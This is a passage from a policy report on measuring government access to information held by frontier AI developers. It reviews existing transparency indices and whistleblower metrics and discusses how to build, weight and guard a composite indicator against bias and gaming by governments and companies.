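|---|---|
| Share covered | People who can report a violation, and those who can report a lawful danger, each divided by all employees and contractors |
| Awareness | Share of staff who can name an outside recipient and know whether the law covers them |
| Independent channel | Whether reports reach someone outside the chain of command, such as independent directors |
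| Time to decision | Median days from a report to a substantive answer, and from a retaliation claim to a ruling |
| Reports | Number of reports and of people making them, by recipient |
| Retaliation claims | Claims filed, by company and type of disclosure where confidentiality allows |
| Outcomes | Claims won, settled, lost, withdrawn and still open |

The first four measure usability and the last three measure use. SB 53 could supply part of the first two. It requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights through workplace notices or an annual written notice that each employee acknowledges. A company that chooses the written notice has to decide who is covered, so it has a list, and regulators could ask how many people are on it without asking for their names. An acknowledgement shows only that an employee received the notice, so a survey would still have to test whether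 employees understood it.

As with incident reports, a low number of whistleblower reports has several possible explanations. Few employees may have serious concerns, or good internal channels may resolve them. Employees may also not know about the outside channel, fear dismissal, or prefer to talk to a journalist. Surveys would help distinguish these explanations. Ten reports in a year are better evidence that concerns are rare or resolved internally if 80% of staff know and trust the channel than if only 15% do. Reports might also rise after a successful awareness campaign while conditions inside the companies improve.

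### What California's first summary could settle

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary of reports from covered employees, separate from the Cal OES summary of incidents. The law requires anonymised and aggregated information only on reports that the attorney general has reviewed. The summary would therefore leave out reports awaiting review and those made only to a federal authority or within a company. It might also leave out a report of a violation from someone who is not a covered employee, because older provisions of the Labor Code protect it.

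A number above zero would show that at least one covered employee had used the channel and that officials had reviewed the report, but not whether officials understood it, acted on it or protected the employee. Zero would show less, although a lack of concern would be an unlikely explanation, given that more than two dozen people had spoken to Mills.

The attorney general could make the first summary more useful by giving the number of reports received as well as reviewed, and by separating alleged violations from dangers that break no law. The summary could also include how many people had tried an internal channel first and how many alleged retaliation. Confidentiality may prevent some of this. In late January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. With so few companies, even a total broken down by subject might help an employer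 identify the person who reported. The attorney general could combine several years of reports before publishing detailed breakdowns, but this would delay the information.

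## Existing indices and trackers of AI transparency

Several organisations already grade AI companies or collect AI laws, and a new indicator would be largely unnecessary if one of them tracked what governments are told. The closest to doing so are Stanford's index of company disclosures, the Future of Life Institute's safety report card, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, a few lists of company commitments, and AGORA, a database of AI law.

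### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on. Each company chose or was assigned one flagship model for scoring. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model (34), the model itself (30) and its use after release (36). Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing how much water a training run consumed counts as much as disclosing a whistleblower policy.

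Two members of the team scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. If both scorers awarded points at the average initial rate, this is a kappa of about 0.75, which corrects for chance agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its scores and the reasons for them. After the companies replied, scores rose by nearly ten points on average, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

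A company can earn a point without disclosing the information. It can explain that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and name the supplier that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the scorers generally award the point if the company is clear about the contract.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Stanford's team |
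| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; Stanford's team for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change in method. Companies wrote their own reports for the first time and used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took the improvement as a sign that the index, together with other measures, was making companies more open.

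The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from earlier ones and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same description in both years could therefore lose a point.

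The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, while the published average fell by 17. Even the six-point fall partly reflects different questions and different models. Mistral lost 37 points, but Stanford had assessed an open model the first time and a closed one the second. Mistral also did not write its own report in 2025, and company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the index team compiled.

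Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Neither company gave this information in 2025. Comparing a company's answers to the same question in different years gives better evidence of a decline in disclosure than comparing averages.

The researchers had good reason to update the questions, since an index that never changed would have no questions about AI agents, for example. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said from the start that later editions would adjust the indicators as AI and AI policy changed. Stanford could have preserved the trend by scoring companies on both the old and new questions for one year, though this would have added to a process that already took a year.

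A few indicators concern government, including whether a developer coordinates evaluations with government bodies and what commitments it has made to them. But the scorers rely on what the company makes public, so they can record that a company says it works with an agency, but not what the agency receives.

### The Future of Life Institute's report card

The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. The fourth edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

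A panel of seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in each domain. Not every expert graded every domain, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute publishes the evidence but keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how the experts turned the evidence into grades. Small differences in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the usual 2.3 for a C+, and the report gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

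One indicator, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", comes closer to measuring government access than anything in Stanford's index. It covers companies' public commitments and their record of reporting serious incidents to governments. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if the experts weighted all ten equally, a company that fell from an A to an F on it would lose only about 0.07 points overall. The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so the experts must accept official reports as true.

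Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition, so comparisons over time are easier than with Stanford's index. However, the panel gained a member, who may grade more strictly. Two indicators also partly measure a company's cooperation or agreement with the institute. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

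The survey and evidence sheets may be more useful than the grades. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external evaluations related to internal use, and it indicated that outside testing finished after a period of broad internal use. A government that relied on those tests would have learned the results after employees were already using the model widely. The institute also found that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published whistleblowing policies, up from one in July 2025.

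### Ratings and lists of company commitments

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It uses 65 weighted criteria that cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-framework domain but leaves the scoring to its panel. In July the panel's grades in this domain ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

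METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies' policies and compares their contents, without giving an overall score. It can show which developers have a policy and which version applied at a given time, provided each copy of the list is dated. One copy gives Anthropic's policy as version 2.2, while the institute's July report already criticises version 3.0 for weakening a promise to pause development.

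Two other trackers appear to have stopped. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which evaluated how companies worked to prevent catastrophic risks, was last updated on 15 September 2025, and his AI Safety Claims site two weeks earlier. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research but adds newer papers itself. Old scores on such sites can look current, as Afghanistan's does in the Right to Information Rating.

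### AGORA, an archive of AI law

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched AGORA in 2024. CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* reports that the archive contains more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and other documents, with more added continuously. Purdue University has worked on the archive from the beginning, and teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon are joining.

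AGORA is an archive run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Each entry is either a whole law or a distinct part of a longer text that deals with AI, according to the observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*. Annotators tag entries by subject, such as the risks they address and the type of regulation they use. The tags make relevant laws easier to find, but an entry can still combine several duties, such as SB 53's incident reports and internal-use summaries.

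The archive keeps old versions, which researchers can download and compare. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2024) is 13.7 MB, and its *AGORA Dataset* (2026), released in June, is 37 MB. This growth is a poor measure of how much AI law there is, because the archive includes bills that never passed and its staff can add old laws at any time.

AGORA's coverage is also uneven. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, report that it is strongest for US federal law enacted between 2020 and 2023, before any of the state frontier laws. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, including by legislative status. It warns that they are mostly US proposals, mainly federal ones. Counting them by subject would therefore reflect what members of Congress proposed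 more than what developers had to do.

### The same questions for each instrument

| Question | Stanford's index | Future of Life Institute's index | SaferAI's ratings | METR's list | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the public or to government? | Public | Mostly public; one indicator on notifying governments | Public | Public | Neither; it holds laws that require both |
| Law or practice? | Practice | Practice, with laws as background | Written company commitments | Written company commitments | Law, plus some company pledges |
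| Would it show a repeal? | Only if companies then published less | In the background notes; in grades only if experts reacted | Only if companies changed their frameworks | Only if companies changed their policies | Yes, if staff updated the entry |
| Would it show a narrowed definition? | Unlikely | Perhaps in the background notes | Only if frameworks adopted it | Only if policies adopted it | In the text, but perhaps not in the tags |
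| Would it show an agency that stops publishing? | No | No | No | No | Only if a document in the archive ordered it |
| Can outsiders check the coding? | Yes: reports, scores and reasons | Partly: evidence but not individual grades | Partly: published criteria and frameworks | Yes, against the policies | Yes: full texts and dated versions |
| Who runs or funds it? | University researchers, mainly at Stanford | A nonprofit; Elon Musk, whose company xAI it grades, gave it $10 million in 2015 | A nonprofit | A nonprofit | Georgetown University; Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch in 2019 |

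It is easier to find out who runs these projects than who pays for them today. Stanford's team is the most open about possible conflicts of interest. One author joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work. Another author helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

None of the instruments would have clearly shown that the US government has lost access to some information since 2025. Stanford's average did fall in the year that President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, but this is probably a coincidence, because the duty required companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department and did not require them to publish anything.

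European regulators' access to information could also shrink without affecting Stanford's scores. Wan and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, apart from a summary of their training data. If the Commission lost its power to demand documents, companies could keep publishing what they publish now.

The company indices are better at showing when companies withdraw their promises. The institute's July report says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

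### Secretive with the public, open with the government

Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Alder publishes a two-page description of its model, but lets a government agency read its internal logs and test the model without safeguards before release. Birch publishes its training data sources, energy use and a long safety framework, but refuses to show officials anything that is not already public.

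The government would know much more about Alder than about Birch, yet Birch would do far better on Stanford's index. Alder could earn a few points by announcing that it works with the agency, but would get none for the logs themselves. Birch would also have a framework for SaferAI to rate and METR to list. The institute's experts might give Alder some credit for external testing if they knew about it. AGORA would show no difference between the companies, because both are subject to the same laws.

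Stanford scored four of the five developers that have announced testing agreements with CAISI on transparency. They averaged 34 points, below the overall average of 41. xAI, which signed an agreement in May 2026, had scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, have no announced agreement.

This does not show that secretive companies are more willing to work with governments, because CAISI has less reason to test small models. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, a small fraction of the cost of a leading model. AI21 Labs trained its 2024 flagship with 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. An indicator of government access should therefore leave such companies out of its average, or their openness will raise the average and hide how little frontier developers publish.

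Chinese developers may disclose more to their government than to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that binding rules on incident reporting give them stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators. In July 2026, all three Chinese companies still received a D or D- for information sharing. These grades do not measure whether the companies send Beijing the reports they owe.

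### What the indices were built to do

These indices were not designed to measure government access. According to its founding paper, Stanford's index was meant to encourage developers to share more information and to show whether they did. The Future of Life Institute wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. SaferAI aims to improve risk management and make companies more accountable, according to a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*

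Public disclosure also informs governments, including those with no legal right to request the information. An official in Canberra can read a system card as easily as an official in Sacramento can. Journalists and researchers can also point out errors that officials might miss, whereas officials with confidential access have fewer people to consult.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In Stanford's 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protections, and some did so because of the index. Trump had by then revoked the federal requirement to report on these protections, so the index helped give officials some of this information again, though probably in less detail. Cumming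 (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time that year.

But companies can stop cooperating. Fourteen of the 19 companies that Stanford contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. Wan and colleagues also found that the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

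### Which parts can be reused

The most useful part of Stanford's index is its procedure. Two people score each item, publish their reasons and let the company respond. An indicator of government access could use the same procedure with fewer questions and fixed wording. The index's existing questions on evaluations with government, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help measure the publication channel.

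Stanford's team also tested whether an AI agent could search for evidence about the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its results. Even with expert checks, using an agent could make more frequent updates practical.

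The institute's evidence on incident notification is more useful than its overall grades. Researchers could also ask companies its survey questions on internal use and external testing again. SaferAI's criteria could help coders judge whether a framework contains enough detail to be informative. METR's list shows which policies to collect. AGORA's texts are a good starting point for coding laws provision by provision, once someone has checked them against official sources and added missing state and European rules.

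No instrument found here records how many confidential reports an agency receives, how deeply officials can examine a model, or how long developers take to tell them about an incident. Nor does any assess whether officials understand the information or act on it. If CAISI lost all five testing agreements, the developers might lose two or three points out of 100 on Stanford's index and a fraction of a grade on the institute's, while AGORA's record of the law would not change.

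## Combining the evidence into an indicator

A new indicator of government access would have to combine several kinds of evidence, making it what statisticians call a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building one. These include choosing what to measure, putting the measures on a common scale, dealing with missing data, setting weights and choosing a rule for combining the scores.

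### Inputs, scales, gaps and weights

The five access channels are the obvious inputs to the indicator. Raw incident counts should be left out because it is unclear what a rise in them means. The indicator should also avoid double counting. California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so an indicator with a separate item for each state's reporting duty would give that duty triple weight.

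Min-max scaling, a common way to put measures on one scale, gives the worst value in the data 0 and the best 100. If notification lags range from 1 to 40 days, a 10-day lag scores 77. If a 200-day lag is later added to the data, the same 10-day lag scores 95. Ranking countries is no better, because ranks stay the same if every government loses access at once. A written scale, such as the 0-to-3 item scores used earlier for legal texts, keeps its meaning from year to year but misses small changes.

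Missing data are harder to handle. Analysts often fill a gap with an estimate, such as the average of the known values. The OECD handbook quotes two statisticians who call this "both seductive and dangerous". Most methods assume that the missing values don't differ systematically from the known ones, and no statistical test can confirm this. The assumption is implausible for frontier AI, where a value is often missing because someone decided to keep it secret. Filling gaps with averages would also give an agency with a poor score a reason to withhold it. It is safer to calculate the indicator twice, once with the lowest plausible values and once with the highest, and publish the range.

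According to the handbook, weights are "essentially value judgements", and equal weights are a judgement too. In its example, a United Nations index of technology, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts chose by comparing measures in pairs. A simpler method, which works for up to about a dozen measures, is to have each expert divide 100 points among them. For frontier AI, the expert panel should include both supporters and critics of regulation. To measure a trend, the indicator's builder should then keep the weights fixed.

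### Three rules of combination

The simplest rule is to average the scores. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root (the fifth root if there are five scores), so low scores pull the result down more than in a simple average. The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score. The table applies all three rules to invented scores, from 1 to 10, for three invented countries.

| | Arden | Brill | Corran |
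|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Compulsory reports | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Publication | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Whistleblowers | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Compelled inquiry | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | **6.0** | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 5.0 | **5.4** |
| Weakest link | 1 | **5** | 3 |

Each country comes first under one of the rules. Arden ranks first on the average because its excellent testing and reports make up for the fact that it can demand almost no records. Using the average is reasonable only if one channel can fully replace another. Under the weakest-link rule, no channel can replace any other, so Arden's strengths do not raise its score. The geometric mean falls between the two, since a strong channel can offset a weak one, but less and less as the weak one approaches zero.

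Access channels seem to be partial substitutes for one another. An agency that tests a model thoroughly has less need for the developer's summary of the same tests. But testing before release won't reveal a break-in three months later, and an agency can't tell from a published framework whether anyone is following it. Partial substitution favours the geometric mean, if the channels are combined at all.

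Within one channel, however, the weakest-link rule fits the links from legal right to understanding better than an average does, because a perfect legal right does not compensate for a report that nobody reads. Similarly, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that an index should multiply attributes instead of averaging them when a high score requires every attribute.

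If any score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero. Starting the scale at 1 avoids this problem, but the choice of starting point then affects the result.

### Discounting access that can end at will

A voluntary agreement may give officials more than a statute does today and nothing next year. One way to allow for this is to multiply each score by the estimated chance that the access will survive the coming year:

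discounted score = current score × chance of survival

Suppose voluntary testing scores 8 and has a 50% chance of surviving, while statutory reports score 5 and have a 95% chance. Multiplying each score by its chance of survival gives 4 for testing and 4.75 for reports, so the reports rank higher. If testing had a 90% chance of surviving, its discounted score would be 7.2, well above that of the reports.

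Nobody knows these probabilities, and the survival of CAISI's first two agreements suggests that voluntary access is not always less durable. The discounted score should therefore appear beside the current one, along with the assumed probabilities. An index that discounts for durability shouldn't also include durability as a separate item, because that would penalise the same weakness twice.

Access on paper and access in practice also need separate columns, because averaging them would hide which one is weak. A country that scores 8 on paper and 2 in practice has a law that developers ignore or officials don't use, so it needs enforcement. A country with the reverse scores also averages 5, but it depends on developers' goodwill and needs legislation.

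### An illustrative American series

The series below scores access on paper at four dates, using events already described. A channel scores 0 if it provides no access, 1 if its access is neither broad nor deep, 2 if it is broad or deep but not both, and 3 if it is both. Each score reflects the best access any American government had under announced agreements and laws in force, including general laws.

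| | 31 Dec 2023 | 1 Feb 2025 | 1 Feb 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Compulsory reports | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Publication | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Whistleblowers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Compelled inquiry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The series does not show the January 2025 repeal of the federal reporting duty. The duty took effect in 2024 and ended before the second date, so the score for compulsory reports is 0 on both dates. The average rises, because CAISI signed its first agreements between the two dates. Changing the weights cannot correct this, because none of the five scores fell.

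Adding a reading for the end of 2024 reveals the loss. Testing and compulsory reports would each score 2 at that date. With all channels weighted equally, the average would fall by 0.4, from 1.4 at the end of 2024 to 1.0 in February 2025. If compulsory reports got half the total weight, the fall would be 1.0. The geometric mean and the weakest link would not show the repeal even with the extra date, because developers had no legal duty to publish and both measures would therefore stay at zero throughout.

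The effect of SB 53 is much easier to see. It raises three scores, so the average rises under any weighting that gives those channels some weight. The average rises by 1.0 with equal weights, and by 0.5 if testing gets 60% of the weight and the other four channels get 10% each. The New York and Illinois laws, which start in January 2027, would bring faster reports but leave all five scores unchanged.

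The five rows do not reflect CAISI's decision to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026, and arguably should not, because the government may still have the findings. If the builder adds a sixth row for the public visibility of government findings, scored 0, 2, 2 and 0, and weights all the rows equally, the average falls from 2.0 to 1.8 during 2026 instead of rising. It falls whenever visibility gets more than half as much weight as testing. Two honest analysts could therefore agree on every score and still report opposite trends because they chose different weights.

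The series also does not show which governments have access. Between the end of 2024 and December 2026, the average for all American governments rose from 1.4 to 2.2. If only federal rights and agreements count, it fell by 0.2, because the score for testing rose by one point and the score for compulsory reports fell by two.

Access in practice is too poorly documented to build a time series. For December 2026, testing might score 2 or 3, publication 2, compelled inquiry 1 or 2, and compulsory reports and whistleblowers 0 to 2 each. These scores assume that governments receive no more than their rights and agreements provide. The average could be between 1.0 and 2.2, and that 1.2-point range equals most of the change in access on paper since 2023.

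### One number or a short table

Supporters of composite indicators argue that a single figure makes trends easy to follow and attracts journalists, and through them politicians, who would never read a table of separate scores. With a table, ministers and their opponents can each quote the scores that suit them, which is harder to do when the scores are combined using weights fixed in advance.

Opponents reply that the weights are arbitrary, and the American series supports this objection, because its average rises or falls in 2026 depending on a weight that has no agreed value. A single figure can also hide a serious failure in one channel, which an indicator of lost access is supposed to reveal.

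A short table works better, with a row for each channel, a separate row for public visibility, and columns for paper and practice. Anyone who needs a headline can count the changes. On paper, between February and December 2026, one channel score rose and four stayed the same, while public visibility fell. The dated list of changes to provisions should accompany the table. Democratic Erosion (2025), a research project, notes that such event data capture detail well but are hard to aggregate for comparisons between countries. Detail matters more here, because the list includes the 2025 repeal regardless of which dates the table compares.

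### Lessons from the dispute over democratic backsliding

Scores in a table still depend on the judgement of the people who assign them. Political scientists have debated this problem in measuring democratic backsliding, in which those in power weaken democratic institutions. Expert-based ratings from the research project V-Dem and the American nonprofit Freedom House fell modestly over about a decade. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections, and found little evidence of it. Governing parties had lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.

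They offered two explanations. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that election results don't capture. Or experts may have become harsher, perhaps because the news contained more stories about threats to democracy. In the second case:

change in score = change in democracy + change in bias

A coder's bias creates a false trend only if it changes over time. Suppose a coder who favours AI regulation has always scored voluntary testing 0.2 points too low. The trend in that coder's scores is still accurate. If the coder then distrusts a new administration and starts scoring identical agreements 0.7 points too low, the indicator falls by half a point even though nothing has changed. A coder who opposes regulation could create a false gain in the same way.

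Knutsen and colleagues, most of whom work on V-Dem, replied that the distinction between objective and subjective measures is exaggerated, because coding that seems factual also involves hidden judgements. They added that modern leaders often weaken courts, the press and civil liberties while leaving elections in place. V-Dem's experts answer specific questions with defined options, and its statistical model reduces the influence of coders who diverge from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's coders became stricter together. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House that most of its analysts work outside the United States, so American worries are less likely to affect their ratings.

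Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict three existing democracy indices and found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, tested for bias in ratings of American democracy. Little and Meng accept in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that these and other tests found no sign of the biases they examined, but say that none directly tested for bias that changes over time.

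Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, then ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem coders. About half gave their view of global democracy before their view of democracy in their own country, and the others did so in the opposite order. Coders who considered the world first rated their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did have significantly more negative views of local restaurants. The result is reassuring about expert ratings, but changing the order of questions is a much weaker influence than years of alarming news, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's coders took part.

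For frontier AI, the dispute is a reason to have coders record facts wherever possible. Little and Meng suggest asking experts what share of the media the state owns instead of asking them to grade press freedom. Similarly, "How many days did evaluators have the model?" is a better question than "Did evaluators have adequate access?" But coders will still need to use some judgement, because facts that are easy to collect, such as the wording of statutes, may not reveal less visible losses of access, such as when an agency stops asking questions.

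High agreement between coders is no protection against shared bias, because two people with the same politics can agree perfectly and both be wrong. An indicator of government access needs further safeguards:

- Recruit coders with opposing views on AI regulation, and publish the trend for each group.
- Remove party names, company names and dates from texts before coding, where this is possible.
- Mix some old texts into each year's batch. If coders now score an unchanged text lower than they did before, their standards have shifted.

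### How governments and developers could game the indicator

Governments and developers that care about their scores may find ways to raise them without improving access. For example, a legislature can pass a law that applies only to models an agency designates, then give the agency no staff to designate any. The law raises the score for access on paper, but the indicator should give it no credit for access in practice until an official has used it. Similarly, Little and Meng note that autocrats set up parties and courts that look democratic but help them stay in power.

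A developer can improve its filing record by sending an agency hundreds of trivial reports, which makes the serious ones harder to find. Counting reports by severity would expose this. A developer can also sign a testing agreement and submit only its least capable model. Measuring the share of major releases tested would reveal this. Coders should record an agreement as unused if nobody has used it for a year.

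The rule for combining scores affects which scores a government has most reason to game. If Arden raised its compelled-inquiry score from 1 to 2, its geometric mean would rise by 15%, while raising testing from 9 to 10 would add only 2%. The geometric mean therefore gives Arden a good reason to fix its weakest channel, but it also makes creating a token investigative power the easiest way for Arden to improve its score.

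The people who run the indicator can also game it by choosing weights after seeing which ones produce the result they want. They should publish the codebook and any weights before scoring begins, and recalculate earlier years' scores whenever they change either.

### Signs that should prompt a closer look

Some changes deserve investigation before they affect a yearly score. The thresholds in the table are only suggestions.

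| Sign | Possible harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Access on paper rises for two years while access in practice does not | New duties have not started yet | Start dates, first filings and staffing |
| A score changes from known to unknown | Officials have a security reason for secrecy | Who withheld the information, and whether officials still receive it |
| Victims or journalists reveal two incidents in a year before the developer tells officials | The developer had not detected them | When the developer's logs first showed the problem |
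| Reports fall by half while use of the models grows | The models have become safer | Changes in definitions, and how many developers filed |
| Evaluators get less time with models than they did the year before | Their tests have become faster | Which tests they dropped |
| A right will soon lapse, or a leading candidate has promised to end it | A replacement is on its way | Pending bills and draft rules |

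If each of the six signs independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 47%. A sign should therefore lead to questions rather than a lower score.

Two of the signs would have appeared in 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments and the press exposed incidents at OpenAI and Google. Another would have appeared in 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Anyone tracking access would then have had several months to ask the Commerce Department what the compulsory reports contained.
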